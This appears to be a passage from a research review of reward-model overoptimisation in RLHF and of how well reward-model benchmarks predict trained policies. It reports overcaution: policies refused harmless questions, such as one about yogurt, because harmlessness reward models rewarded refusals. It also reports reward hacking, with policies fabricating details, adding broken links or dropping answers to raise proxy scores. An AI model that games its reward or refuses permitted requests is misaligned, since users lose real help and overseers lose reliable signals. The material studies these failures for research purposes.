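The Anthropic researchers also devised a check that uses only existing human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then optimised policies against a model from the first half and scored the same outputs with models from the second. As in an ordinary held-out test, if the first model overrates an output because of a chance pattern in its half of the data, a model trained on the other half should not make the same mistake.

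They repeated this with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the second-half model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against smaller ones eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter model.

A gap between the two scores is good evidence of overoptimisation, but the lack of a gap is weak evidence against it. Both halves of the comparison data came from the same crowdworkers, who often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Both reward models can learn to favour such links, and a policy that adds them will then raise both scores. The models can also share errors from pretraining. If both start from the same language model and it cannot distinguish a true claim from a plausible false one, training them on different halves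 of the data will not help.

Suppose a policy's score rises by 2 points on the first model and 1.5 on the second, while the real improvement is worth 0.5. For a typical pair of responses, these gains correspond to people preferring the new response 88%, 82% and 62% of the time. Comparing the two scores would reveal the half-point difference between the models, but not that both overestimate the improvement by at least a point. The researchers warn that the two models may fail in the same way. When crowdworkers compared versions of a policy from different stages of training, the policy had improved, but their preferences did not match the reward models' predictions. Distribution shift explained a significant part of the mismatch.

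### Harmlessness models that reward refusals

Some of the Anthropic researchers' early policies gave exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers traced this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a skilful answer to a difficult request. As a result, a simple refusal was enough for a high score. The policy's harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the usual range. The policy was therefore overoptimised for harmlessness and probably underoptimised for helpfulness.

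Lee, Cho and Park (October 2026) found a more extreme case in reward models trained on the same dataset. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, they trained policies based on Llama 2 7B to follow a stated balance of aims, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The harmlessness reward model was a version of GPT-2 trained on the harmlessness part of the Anthropic data. When the balance favoured harmlessness, policies refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a harmlessness model not used in training gave them negative scores.

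The fault affected every training method in the comparison. It did not appear on a second dataset, BeaverTails, whose prompts are harmful enough that refusing is correct. This suggests why held-out accuracy could fail to reveal it. If most of the test prompts invite harmful answers, a reward model that always favours refusals will usually match the human choice, and the mistake causes problems only when a policy also refuses harmless questions.

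Lee and colleagues name only this one question and don't count the refusals, so the case doesn't show how common the problem is. The second scorer is also a reward model, but the refusal is clearly wrong whatever its score. GPT-2 is far weaker than the models that current reward models are built on, but similar shortcuts have appeared elsewhere. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

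### Measurements on newer models

The most detailed recent measurement is by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy, after adjusting the amount of training data so that both proxies had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%. Their gold reward is the average of two reward models of 8 billion parameters. They put proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and calculate

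unsupported share = 1 − (rise in gold reward / rise in proxy reward).

If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the unsupported share of the proxy gain is 40%. The policies were also asked ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist.

| Policy and proxy | Unsupported share of the proxy gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
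|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy before optimisation | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama policy before optimisation | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The unsupported share depended much more on the policy than on which proxy it was optimised against. This fits weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. But the equally accurate proxies led to opposite behaviour. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that explain how to look something up, and the policies trained on it mostly stopped answering. Their share of correct answers to the factual questions fell from 41% to 21% for the Qwen policy and from 35% to 2% for the Llama policy. The Qwen proxy gave higher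 scores to confident details. Wang and colleagues say that policies trained on it learned to fabricate, but both policies already fabricated in most cases before optimisation, so the proxy strengthened an existing tendency.

The gold reward levelled off in these runs and hardly fell. In one, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward continued to rise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty the gold reward fell somewhat further. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, because a policy that stops changing near the peak does not reach the point where the gold reward declines.

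The decline can also come early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions and measured whether its answers were correct, so it needed no gold model. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. After training, 141 of 320 test answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also contained more citations and legal jargon. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee safety because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small but well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour.

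### What a gold model can and cannot show about people

A gold model can score millions of responses by one fixed standard, which no group of annotators could do. This lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the size of the proxy, and see its effect on the whole curve. Coste and colleagues used this setup to repeat the experiment with openly available models and to add label noise. Such experiments show that a reward model trained on another scorer's choices can be a useful guide at first but become misleading later, even when the labels contain no errors.

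Experiments scored by a gold reward model cannot show whether that model is right. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, although the sponge is the usual answer, so the experiment counts a move from sponge to pothole as an improvement. Gao and colleagues describe this as their main limitation. Their design measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people actually want. Annotators may, for instance, choose a response that only appears to do what they asked.

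The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes. In the original experiment both were GPT-3 models. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models, but both come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project and build on the same Qwen and Llama families as the proxies. They checked the gold reward with judges from a different family, Gemma, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. This makes an error specific to Qwen and Llama less likely, but the judges are language models too. If all these models overrate the same kind of answer, the measured gap between proxy and gold reward will be too small.

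Stiennon and colleagues observed the same rise and fall with human labellers judging summaries, so the pattern does not depend on gold models. The position of the peak is much less certain, because it changes with the size of the proxy, the amount of data and the method of optimisation, and because human labels are noisier than those in most gold-model experiments. Even if such an experiment shows that the gold reward peaks at 6 nats, a developer still needs human judgements at several stages of training to find where people's approval peaks.

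## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the optimised policy

Optimising a policy against a reward model takes far more computation than scoring a set of comparisons, so developers often choose between reward models using a benchmark, a published set of test comparisons. This is useful only if reward models that do well on the benchmark also lead to better policies. To test this, researchers optimise the same starting policy against each of several reward models, evaluate the resulting policies independently, and correlate those results with the benchmark scores. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. Both range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

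### The first benchmarks

RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each has one chosen and one rejected response, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Many of the pairs come from older tests of language models, and the builders verified their labels by hand. Others pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, such as working code with a buggy version.

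Two more benchmarks, RM-Bench and RMB, followed in the same year. RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the responses to test whether a reward model favours style over substance. It also compares pairs, so chance accuracy is 50%. RMB takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots and uses a language model as the judge. Some of its tests involve picking the best of several responses, which lowers chance accuracy. RMB also examines results from best-of-n sampling.

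As reward models improved, RewardBench became a poor guide to the best of them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among top models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy after training. Developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained.

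### What RewardBench 2 tests

The successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are messages that real users sent to chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. It also excludes any overlap with twenty common tests of language models. Otherwise, a reward model could seem to predict a policy's result on a test only because the benchmark and the test shared questions.

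| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Source of the label | Top reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models that must agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then a manual check | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the correct answer | A majority of sampled solutions, then a manual check | 77.6 |
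| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as the request requires | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked | The wrong responses answer an altered question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | A manual check | 81.2 |

In the focus domain, for example, a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The right response gives them, while the wrong ones discuss the bombings' effect on the environment or on later diplomacy. None of the labels records which response a person liked better. Annotators' disagreement therefore limits accuracy much less here, but a high score also shows less about how well a reward model predicts people's tastes.

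In RewardBench 2, each prompt outside the ties domain has one right response and three wrong ones. A reward model succeeds only if it scores the right one above all the others, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This is harder than comparing two responses. Suppose a reward model scores the right response higher in 90% of pairs. If it gets all three pairs wrong on every prompt it fails, it still succeeds on 90% of prompts. If each mistake falls on a different prompt, it succeeds on only 70%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, though harder prompts also contributed to the difference.

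The ties domain differs in that its questions have several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. A reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among the right ones, because a policy trained on arbitrary preferences between red and green would learn to give only one of them.

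The highest average in Malik and colleagues' results is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A model nine times as large follows with 82.1. General-purpose language models also do well as judges but score lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. All these models date from 2025, and later ones may score higher. The final score weights each domain equally, so the 102 prompts on ties count as much as the 495 on focus. Sampling error in the small domains therefore strongly affects the average, which has a 95% margin of about ±2 points for a leading model.

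### RewardBench 2 and best-of-n sampling

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open Allen Institute for AI model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the test's own scoring method graded that response. Across the reward models, the average benchmark score and the average test result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

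The factuality domain was the best single predictor. The maths domain predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well, so a developer with a particular use in mind may learn more from the score in one domain than from the average score. The focus and ties domains were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those abilities.

The correlation also depends on the policy. The researchers first tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Most of the 16 responses were correct, so it mattered little which one a reward model chose, and results on the different tests stopped correlating even with each other. The researchers therefore used a weaker policy, which gave a clearer signal. The 0.87 figure applies when the choice of response makes a large difference, so a developer with a strong policy and easy prompts should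 expect a weaker correlation.

### High scores and poor PPO results

The same researchers also trained policies with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models and again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They measured each policy by its average score on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version of Tulu trained directly on preferences, without a reward model, scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
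|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with preference data that include the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| As above, but with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with preference data from other prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

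The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at picking responses in best-of-n sampling. But PPO against it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while PPO against a reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1.

One comparison isolates the effect of the underlying model. Two reward models built on Tulu and one built on Llama Instruct had the same preference data, learning rate and number of training passes. The Llama-based model scored 69.4 on the benchmark, and the Tulu-based models scored 60.0 and 59.1. After PPO, the policy trained against the Llama-based model averaged 56.4, and the policies trained against the Tulu-based models averaged 59.5 and 60.3. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty.

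Tulu and Llama Instruct both start from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in later training. A mismatch in that later training was apparently enough to spoil the result. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour responses written by the model they were built from or by its close relatives. This shows that the underlying model influences the scores, but does not explain why PPO works less well when that model differs from the policy.

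Other studies give mixed evidence on how general the effect is. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not support was about the same whether or not the proxy and the policy came from the same family. Some reward models have also greatly improved policies from a different family, as the work on personal preferences below shows. Malik and colleagues' finding rests on five mismatched runs with one starting policy. It is a good reason to test a reward model with the intended policy, but it does not establish that a mismatch always does harm. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the policy's own base model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

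### Human votes and checkable answers

Frick and colleagues designed their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), to predict what people would think of a trained policy. Its two parts use different kinds of label.

The first part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better response. This part contains 16,038 response pairs from 20 models, with votes by 6,120 people on prompts in more than 121 languages. The main measure is pairwise accuracy excluding tied votes, so chance is 50%. Because each response comes from a known model, the researchers could also rank the 20 models by a reward model's scores and compare that ranking with the human one. They also measured whether a reward model's confidence about which models are better was appropriate.

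The second part replaces votes with answers that a program can check. Its 2,555 prompts come from existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 responses, and the test's own checker marked each one right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. In the pairwise version, a reward model compares one right and one wrong response from the same language model, so chance accuracy is again 50%.

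Pairwise accuracy varied a lot by subject. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%, but it was right on 79% of the mathematics pairs and only 59% of the pairs on graduate-level science, where no model exceeded 63%. A baseline based on verbosity averaged 46%, so longer responses were not generally the right ones.

The 32 responses also allow a direct test of best-of-n sampling. Researchers have the reward model choose from sets of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 responses, and plot how often its choice is correct. A good reward model's curve keeps rising, because a larger set is more likely to include a right answer. On the programming test, many reward models' curves rose and then fell, because larger sets more often included wrong answers that the models overrated. Pairwise accuracy cannot show this decline, because each comparison has only two responses.

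To see which measures matter in practice, Frick and colleagues trained versions of one language model with different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena for people to vote on. Pairwise accuracy best predicted how the trained policies did, and its correlation with the human results reached 0.77. Ranking 20 language models correctly is a coarser test, because a reward model can misjudge many of the individual responses that training depends on and still get the averages in the right order. They also recommend checking lower-bound performance, meaning how a reward model does where it is weakest. An average can hide a weak domain that an optimised policy can exploit.

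This is the most direct evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts what people think of a trained policy, because human voters judged the final policies. However, it covers only a few reward models, because testing them this way is expensive, and every policy was trained from the same starting model.

### Ten reward models, each serving in turn as the gold model

Human votes are too expensive for a large experiment, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) returned to the gold-model design in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. To get many pairs of proxy and gold models, they trained ten reward models on the same set of about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They chose the flips so that any two training sets disagree on a share of labels equal to the difference between their flipped shares. For example, the training sets with 10% and 25% of their labels flipped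 disagree on 15% of the comparisons.

Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on RewardBench responses. They also optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against every reward model, using best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty.

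To compare the policies, they calculated a figure they call the normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (gold reward after optimising against the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimising against the gold model − starting gold reward).

For example, a starting policy might have a gold reward of 1, which rises to 3 after optimising directly against the gold model and to 2.2 after optimising against the proxy. The ratio is then 1.2/2, or 0.6, meaning the proxy delivered 60% of the possible improvement. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A negative ratio means the policy ended up worse than it started. Dividing by the possible improvement makes results comparable across the ten gold models, which score on different scales.

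| Relationship between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-n sampling | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

If the Kendall correlation between two rankings is τ and there are no ties, they put a share (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order. The more accurate of two of these proxies therefore gives the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n sampling and 73% of the time with PPO. The last row concerns only the most accurate proxy. The value in that row would be 1 if this proxy's policy were always the best of the nine, 0.5 if it were always second best, and about 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random. Picking the most accurate reward model is clearly better than choosing one at random, but it often misses the best policy.

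The Spearman correlation of 0.61 that Wen and colleagues report for PPO in their main experiment is uncertain, because their separate test of KL penalties on the same reward models gave 0.48 without a penalty. The correlation rose to 0.67 with β = 0.05 and was 0.63 with β = 0.1. A moderate penalty keeps the policy nearer its starting point, where a reward model's mistakes are easier to predict. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38 as the penalty grew, so accuracy was worse at identifying the best reward model with a penalty than without one, even though it was better at ordering the whole set.

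Flipping labels at random also makes the task artificially simple. The ten reward models share a base model and training prompts, and differ mainly in how much random noise they learned from. Real reward models differ in systematic ways, such as a tendency to score long answers higher, which accuracy may not reveal. Wen and colleagues varied the reward models in two other ways, by building them on Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and by training them on different amounts of data. The correlation was much lower when only the amount of data differed, possibly because those reward models were similar in accuracy. Wen and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models, with GPT-4o judging the policies' answers. Higher RewardBench accuracy again went with better results overall, but reward models of similar accuracy gave noticeably different results.

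### Which test comparisons predict best

Wen and colleagues then changed the test set to see what would make accuracy a better predictor. When they used responses written by the policy to be optimised, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling. Responses from Vicuna, an older model, gave a correlation of 0.70 for best-of-n sampling, higher than the policy's own responses did.

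The quality of the responses in a test pair mattered more than which model wrote them. The researchers ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-n sampling, and a very good response against a middling one for PPO. PPO without a penalty moves the policy further than best-of-n sampling does, towards responses near the top of the ranking, so the reward model's scores there have the most effect. Many benchmarks pair good answers with plainly wrong ones, and accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence of how a reward model will score responses from a policy that has already improved.

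Accuracy can predict the policy's results less well when the test prompts differ from the prompts used for optimisation. With best-of-n sampling, the policy's results in mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO this pattern disappeared, and the correlation was only 0.15 for mathematics prompts but 0.31 for safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one type of prompt changes the policy's behaviour on the others. Best-of-n sampling has no such effect because it treats every prompt separately. When the researchers had GPT-4o reword the test prompts, the correlation for PPO fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew, while the correlation for best-of-n sampling changed less.

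Accuracy predicted the optimised policy better when each prompt had more responses. With five responses per prompt, which form ten pairs, accuracy on all ten pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and 0.67 for PPO, compared with 0.64 for both with two responses. For a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt was generally better than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

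Ranking five responses takes more work than choosing between two, so the researchers also simulated noisy human annotators who sort responses by comparing them in pairs, and held the number of comparisons fixed. Extra responses still helped with best-of-n sampling, although the benefit soon ran out when few comparisons were allowed. Extra responses gave no significant advantage with PPO.

Expected calibration error predicted the policy results poorly, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO, while accuracy on the same responses reached a correlation of about two thirds. This is unsurprising for best-of-n sampling, because the scale of the scores affects calibration but not which response is chosen. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate on RewardBench 2, but it did not optimise any policies, so it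 does not contradict the weak result here. Calibration may correlate with accuracy across published reward models and still add little to accuracy as a predictor of policy results.

### Cultural preferences

Most of these benchmarks measure general quality, mostly in English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for ten cultures, each with its own language. Its 8,576 sets of four responses cover cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. Each set has one right response, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers produced the right responses by giving a strong language model a reference text about the culture, and the wrong ones by giving language models references that did not match. Three human annotators checked 200 sets from each culture and agreed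 more than 80% of the time.

The language model Qwen3-235B, acting as a judge, had the highest average, 76.5%. Seven of the ten best were generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of returning only a score. Reward models were consistently good on safety and weakest on values.

Zhang and colleagues optimised policies in two ways and measured the results on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge. With best-of-16 sampling and 20 reward models, CARB scores had strong positive Spearman correlations with the test results. They also did 17 training runs with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Across these runs, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in test results (a correlation above 0.77), while M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into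 other languages, explained less than 10% (a correlation below 0.32).

Translating general questions therefore does not produce a good test of cultural knowledge, and a benchmark predicts better when it resembles the intended use. However, the agreement may come partly from shared methods. GPT-4o helped to write the benchmark's prompts and graded the policies' open-ended answers, so its standard of cultural appropriateness could influence both the benchmark scores and the policies' grades. The 17 reward models had various base models, while the policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, so the strong correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mismatch between reward model and policy always makes benchmark scores misleading.

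### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each of the 2,830 pairs starts from a real user's question and a list of things that user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" response that covers them and a "rejected" response that deliberately avoids them. Chance accuracy is 50%. Human raters gave both similar marks for general quality, although the rejected responses scored about half a point lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. On the user's own list, the chosen responses averaged nearly 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

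In the standard test, the reward model receives the question and the responses but nothing about the user. Gemini 3 Flash itself had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%. When the researchers also gave it the user's list, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. The labels are therefore consistent, and the reward models score lower in the standard test because they lack information about the user.

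For the policy tests, Ma and colleagues used six reward models and a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model judged how well each answer met the user's list. Accuracy on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the results of best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with those of PPO. For two older sets of personal comparisons, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but six reward models are too few to support that claim, because two random rankings of six items have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

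The paper supports its rankings with narrow confidence intervals, which come from testing each reward model on about a thousand pairs per subject area. These intervals show that the six accuracy figures are reliable, but not that the relationship between accuracy and policy results would hold for a seventh reward model.

The individual results are more revealing than the correlations. InternLM2-7B had the highest accuracy of the six reward models, 71%, and gave the best policy with both methods. InternLM2-1.8B gave the second-best policy with both methods, though its accuracy was only 54%, close to guessing. PPO against it raised the policy's average score from 0.14 to 0.33, while PPO against InternLM2-20B, which had 66% accuracy, lowered the score from 0.14 to 0.08. None of the six reward models came from the same family as the policy, so a mismatch alone does not prevent a large improvement.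 PPO ran without a KL penalty, which may explain some of the extreme results.

### Many models compared with two good ones

Accuracy can correlate strongly with policy performance across a wide range of reward models and still be useless for choosing among the good ones. For example, the published figures from Malik and colleagues' PPO runs give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result across all 17 reward models. Most of this correlation comes from the three models with flipped labels, which have very low scores and poor policies. Without those three models, the correlation is −0.72, because the mismatched reward models combine high benchmark scores with weak policies.

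Removing the mismatched models as well leaves nine that suit the policy. Their benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but their PPO results span 1.2. The correlation between the two is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine runs. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a suitable reward model is reasonably accurate. A score of 20 on this benchmark is a good reason to reject a reward model, but among suitable models a score of 68 is no better than a score of 50.

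The effect of a narrow range can be calculated. Suppose each extra benchmark point improves the policy by an average of b, the benchmark scores have a standard deviation of s, and other influences on the policy have a standard deviation of e. The correlation is then

r = bs / √(b²s² + e²).

If the correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality is 0.87 over a wide range of reward models, and the good ones have only a third of the spread in accuracy, the correlation among the good ones falls to about 0.51 on the same benchmark. If the results are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen reward models gives the better policy about 84% of the time over the wide range and 67% of the time among the good ones. The chance is lower still when the two scores are close.

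Reward models with the same accuracy can still produce policies that perform differently, because other factors also affect the result. Two of Malik and colleagues' reward models scored 63.4% on PPE's human-preference test, but the PPO result was 60.3 with the one built on Tulu and 55.8 with the one built on Llama Instruct. The sampling error on 16,038 votes is less than a percentage point, so a larger test set could not have predicted this difference.

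*R-Align* (2026) reports the same problem with generative reward models. On three benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and the trained policies' results was only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22. On one of them, HelpSteer3, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and differences within that range are hard to measure and may not matter. A score that also counts whether the reward model gave sound reasons for its choice had a correlation of 0.95 with the policies' results on HelpSteer3. A reward model can choose the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, and the same reason will lead to wrong choices elsewhere. Other groups need to confirm a correlation this high, and the method cannot be used on reward models that return only a number.

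A reward model's size can also matter more than its benchmark rank. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a series of NVIDIA reasoning models, describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. Higher RewardBench scores did not always give better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. The policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model earned higher rewards by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length stayed much more stable, ArenaHard results were the best, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

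*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proposes versions of accuracy that take into account how likely the starting policy is to write each response. Ordinary accuracy treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally harmful, but a mistake about a response that the starting policy would almost never write has little effect on training, while one about a common response can redirect it. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually correlated better with the policies' results than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases. The measures also require knowledge of the starting policy, so the same reward model can get different scores for developers who start from different policies.

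## Why equally accurate reward models lead to different policies

Held-out accuracy measures how often a reward model makes mistakes, but not how large they are or which responses they affect. Equally accurate reward models can therefore lead to opposite behaviour, as the two proxies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* did. Still, part of the loss from optimising an imperfect reward model follows from its accuracy alone. A simple model of random errors shows how large that part is and what it leaves unexplained.

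### Selection on random errors

Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, r = r* + z. The gold score r* and the noise z are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_r and σ. A response with a high proxy score is then probably better than average, but it has probably also had a lucky error, and selecting by the proxy selects for both. Wen and colleagues call this the regressional Goodhart effect. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. On average, a response with proxy score c has a gold score of

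c × σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²),

so the fraction is the share of a proxy gain that is real.

Accuracy depends on the same two standard deviations. Wen and colleagues write it as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a closed form, which the following derivation (not theirs) gives. Take two responses to one prompt. Divide the difference in their gold scores by its standard deviation, do the same for the difference in their noise, and plot the results as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. A vertical line through the origin separates the cases in which the gold score favours the first response from those in which it favours the second. For the proxy, the dividing line is tilted from the vertical by the angle θ = arctan(σ/σ_r). The two scores disagree only in the two wedges between these lines, which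 take up 2θ of the full angle 2π. Accuracy is therefore

A = 1 − θ/π = 1 − arctan(σ/σ_r)/π.

Because cos²θ equals σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²),

real share of the proxy gain = cos²(π(1 − A)).

| Accuracy against the gold score | Noise relative to the gold spread (σ/σ_r) | Real share of the proxy gain | Best-of-n gain relative to a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.96 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
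| 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is cos θ. For a given n, best-of-n sampling selects a response whose proxy score is a fixed number of standard deviations above average. Its gold score is cos θ times as many gold standard deviations above average. At 75% accuracy, the proxy overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but selection still achieves 71% of the possible gain.

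The table assumes error-free labels and pairs drawn at random from the starting policy. If two annotators agree 75% of the time, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to about 78% against error-free labels. The real share is then 0.59 instead of 0.35.

If reward-model errors are independent normal noise, two equally accurate reward models give the same average gold reward at every n. That average never falls as n grows, because it is a fixed positive fraction of the proxy reward, which rises with n. Such noise can therefore explain why gold reward gains are smaller than proxy reward gains, but it cannot explain a fall in gold reward or a difference in gold reward between equally accurate reward models.

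In best-of-n experiments, Wen and colleagues found that some pairs of proxy and gold models lay well away from the curve that the noise model predicts. The gold reward hardly fell as n increased when the gold model was trained on clean labels. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably against nearly every proxy, even when the proxy's accuracy was similar to that in pairs that showed no fall.

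### Rare but large errors

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate and still fail under strong selection. Suppose a reward model correctly scores all but one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses. Gold scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The misscored responses have a gold score of 0, but the reward model gives them 5.

About one in 5,000 random pairs contains a response that the reward model overrates, and the model orders half of those pairs wrongly. Its accuracy is therefore 99.99%, and a test set of 7,000 comparisons would contain fewer than one mistake on average. But best-of-n sampling returns an overrated response nearly every time one appears among the n samples.

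| n | Chance of returning an overrated response | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.76 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

This example produces the familiar rise and fall with a reward model that could not be distinguished from a perfect one by any ordinary test. The damage from the flaw depends on the amount of optimisation. The flaw is irrelevant at n = 16 but cancels the whole gain at n = 60,000.

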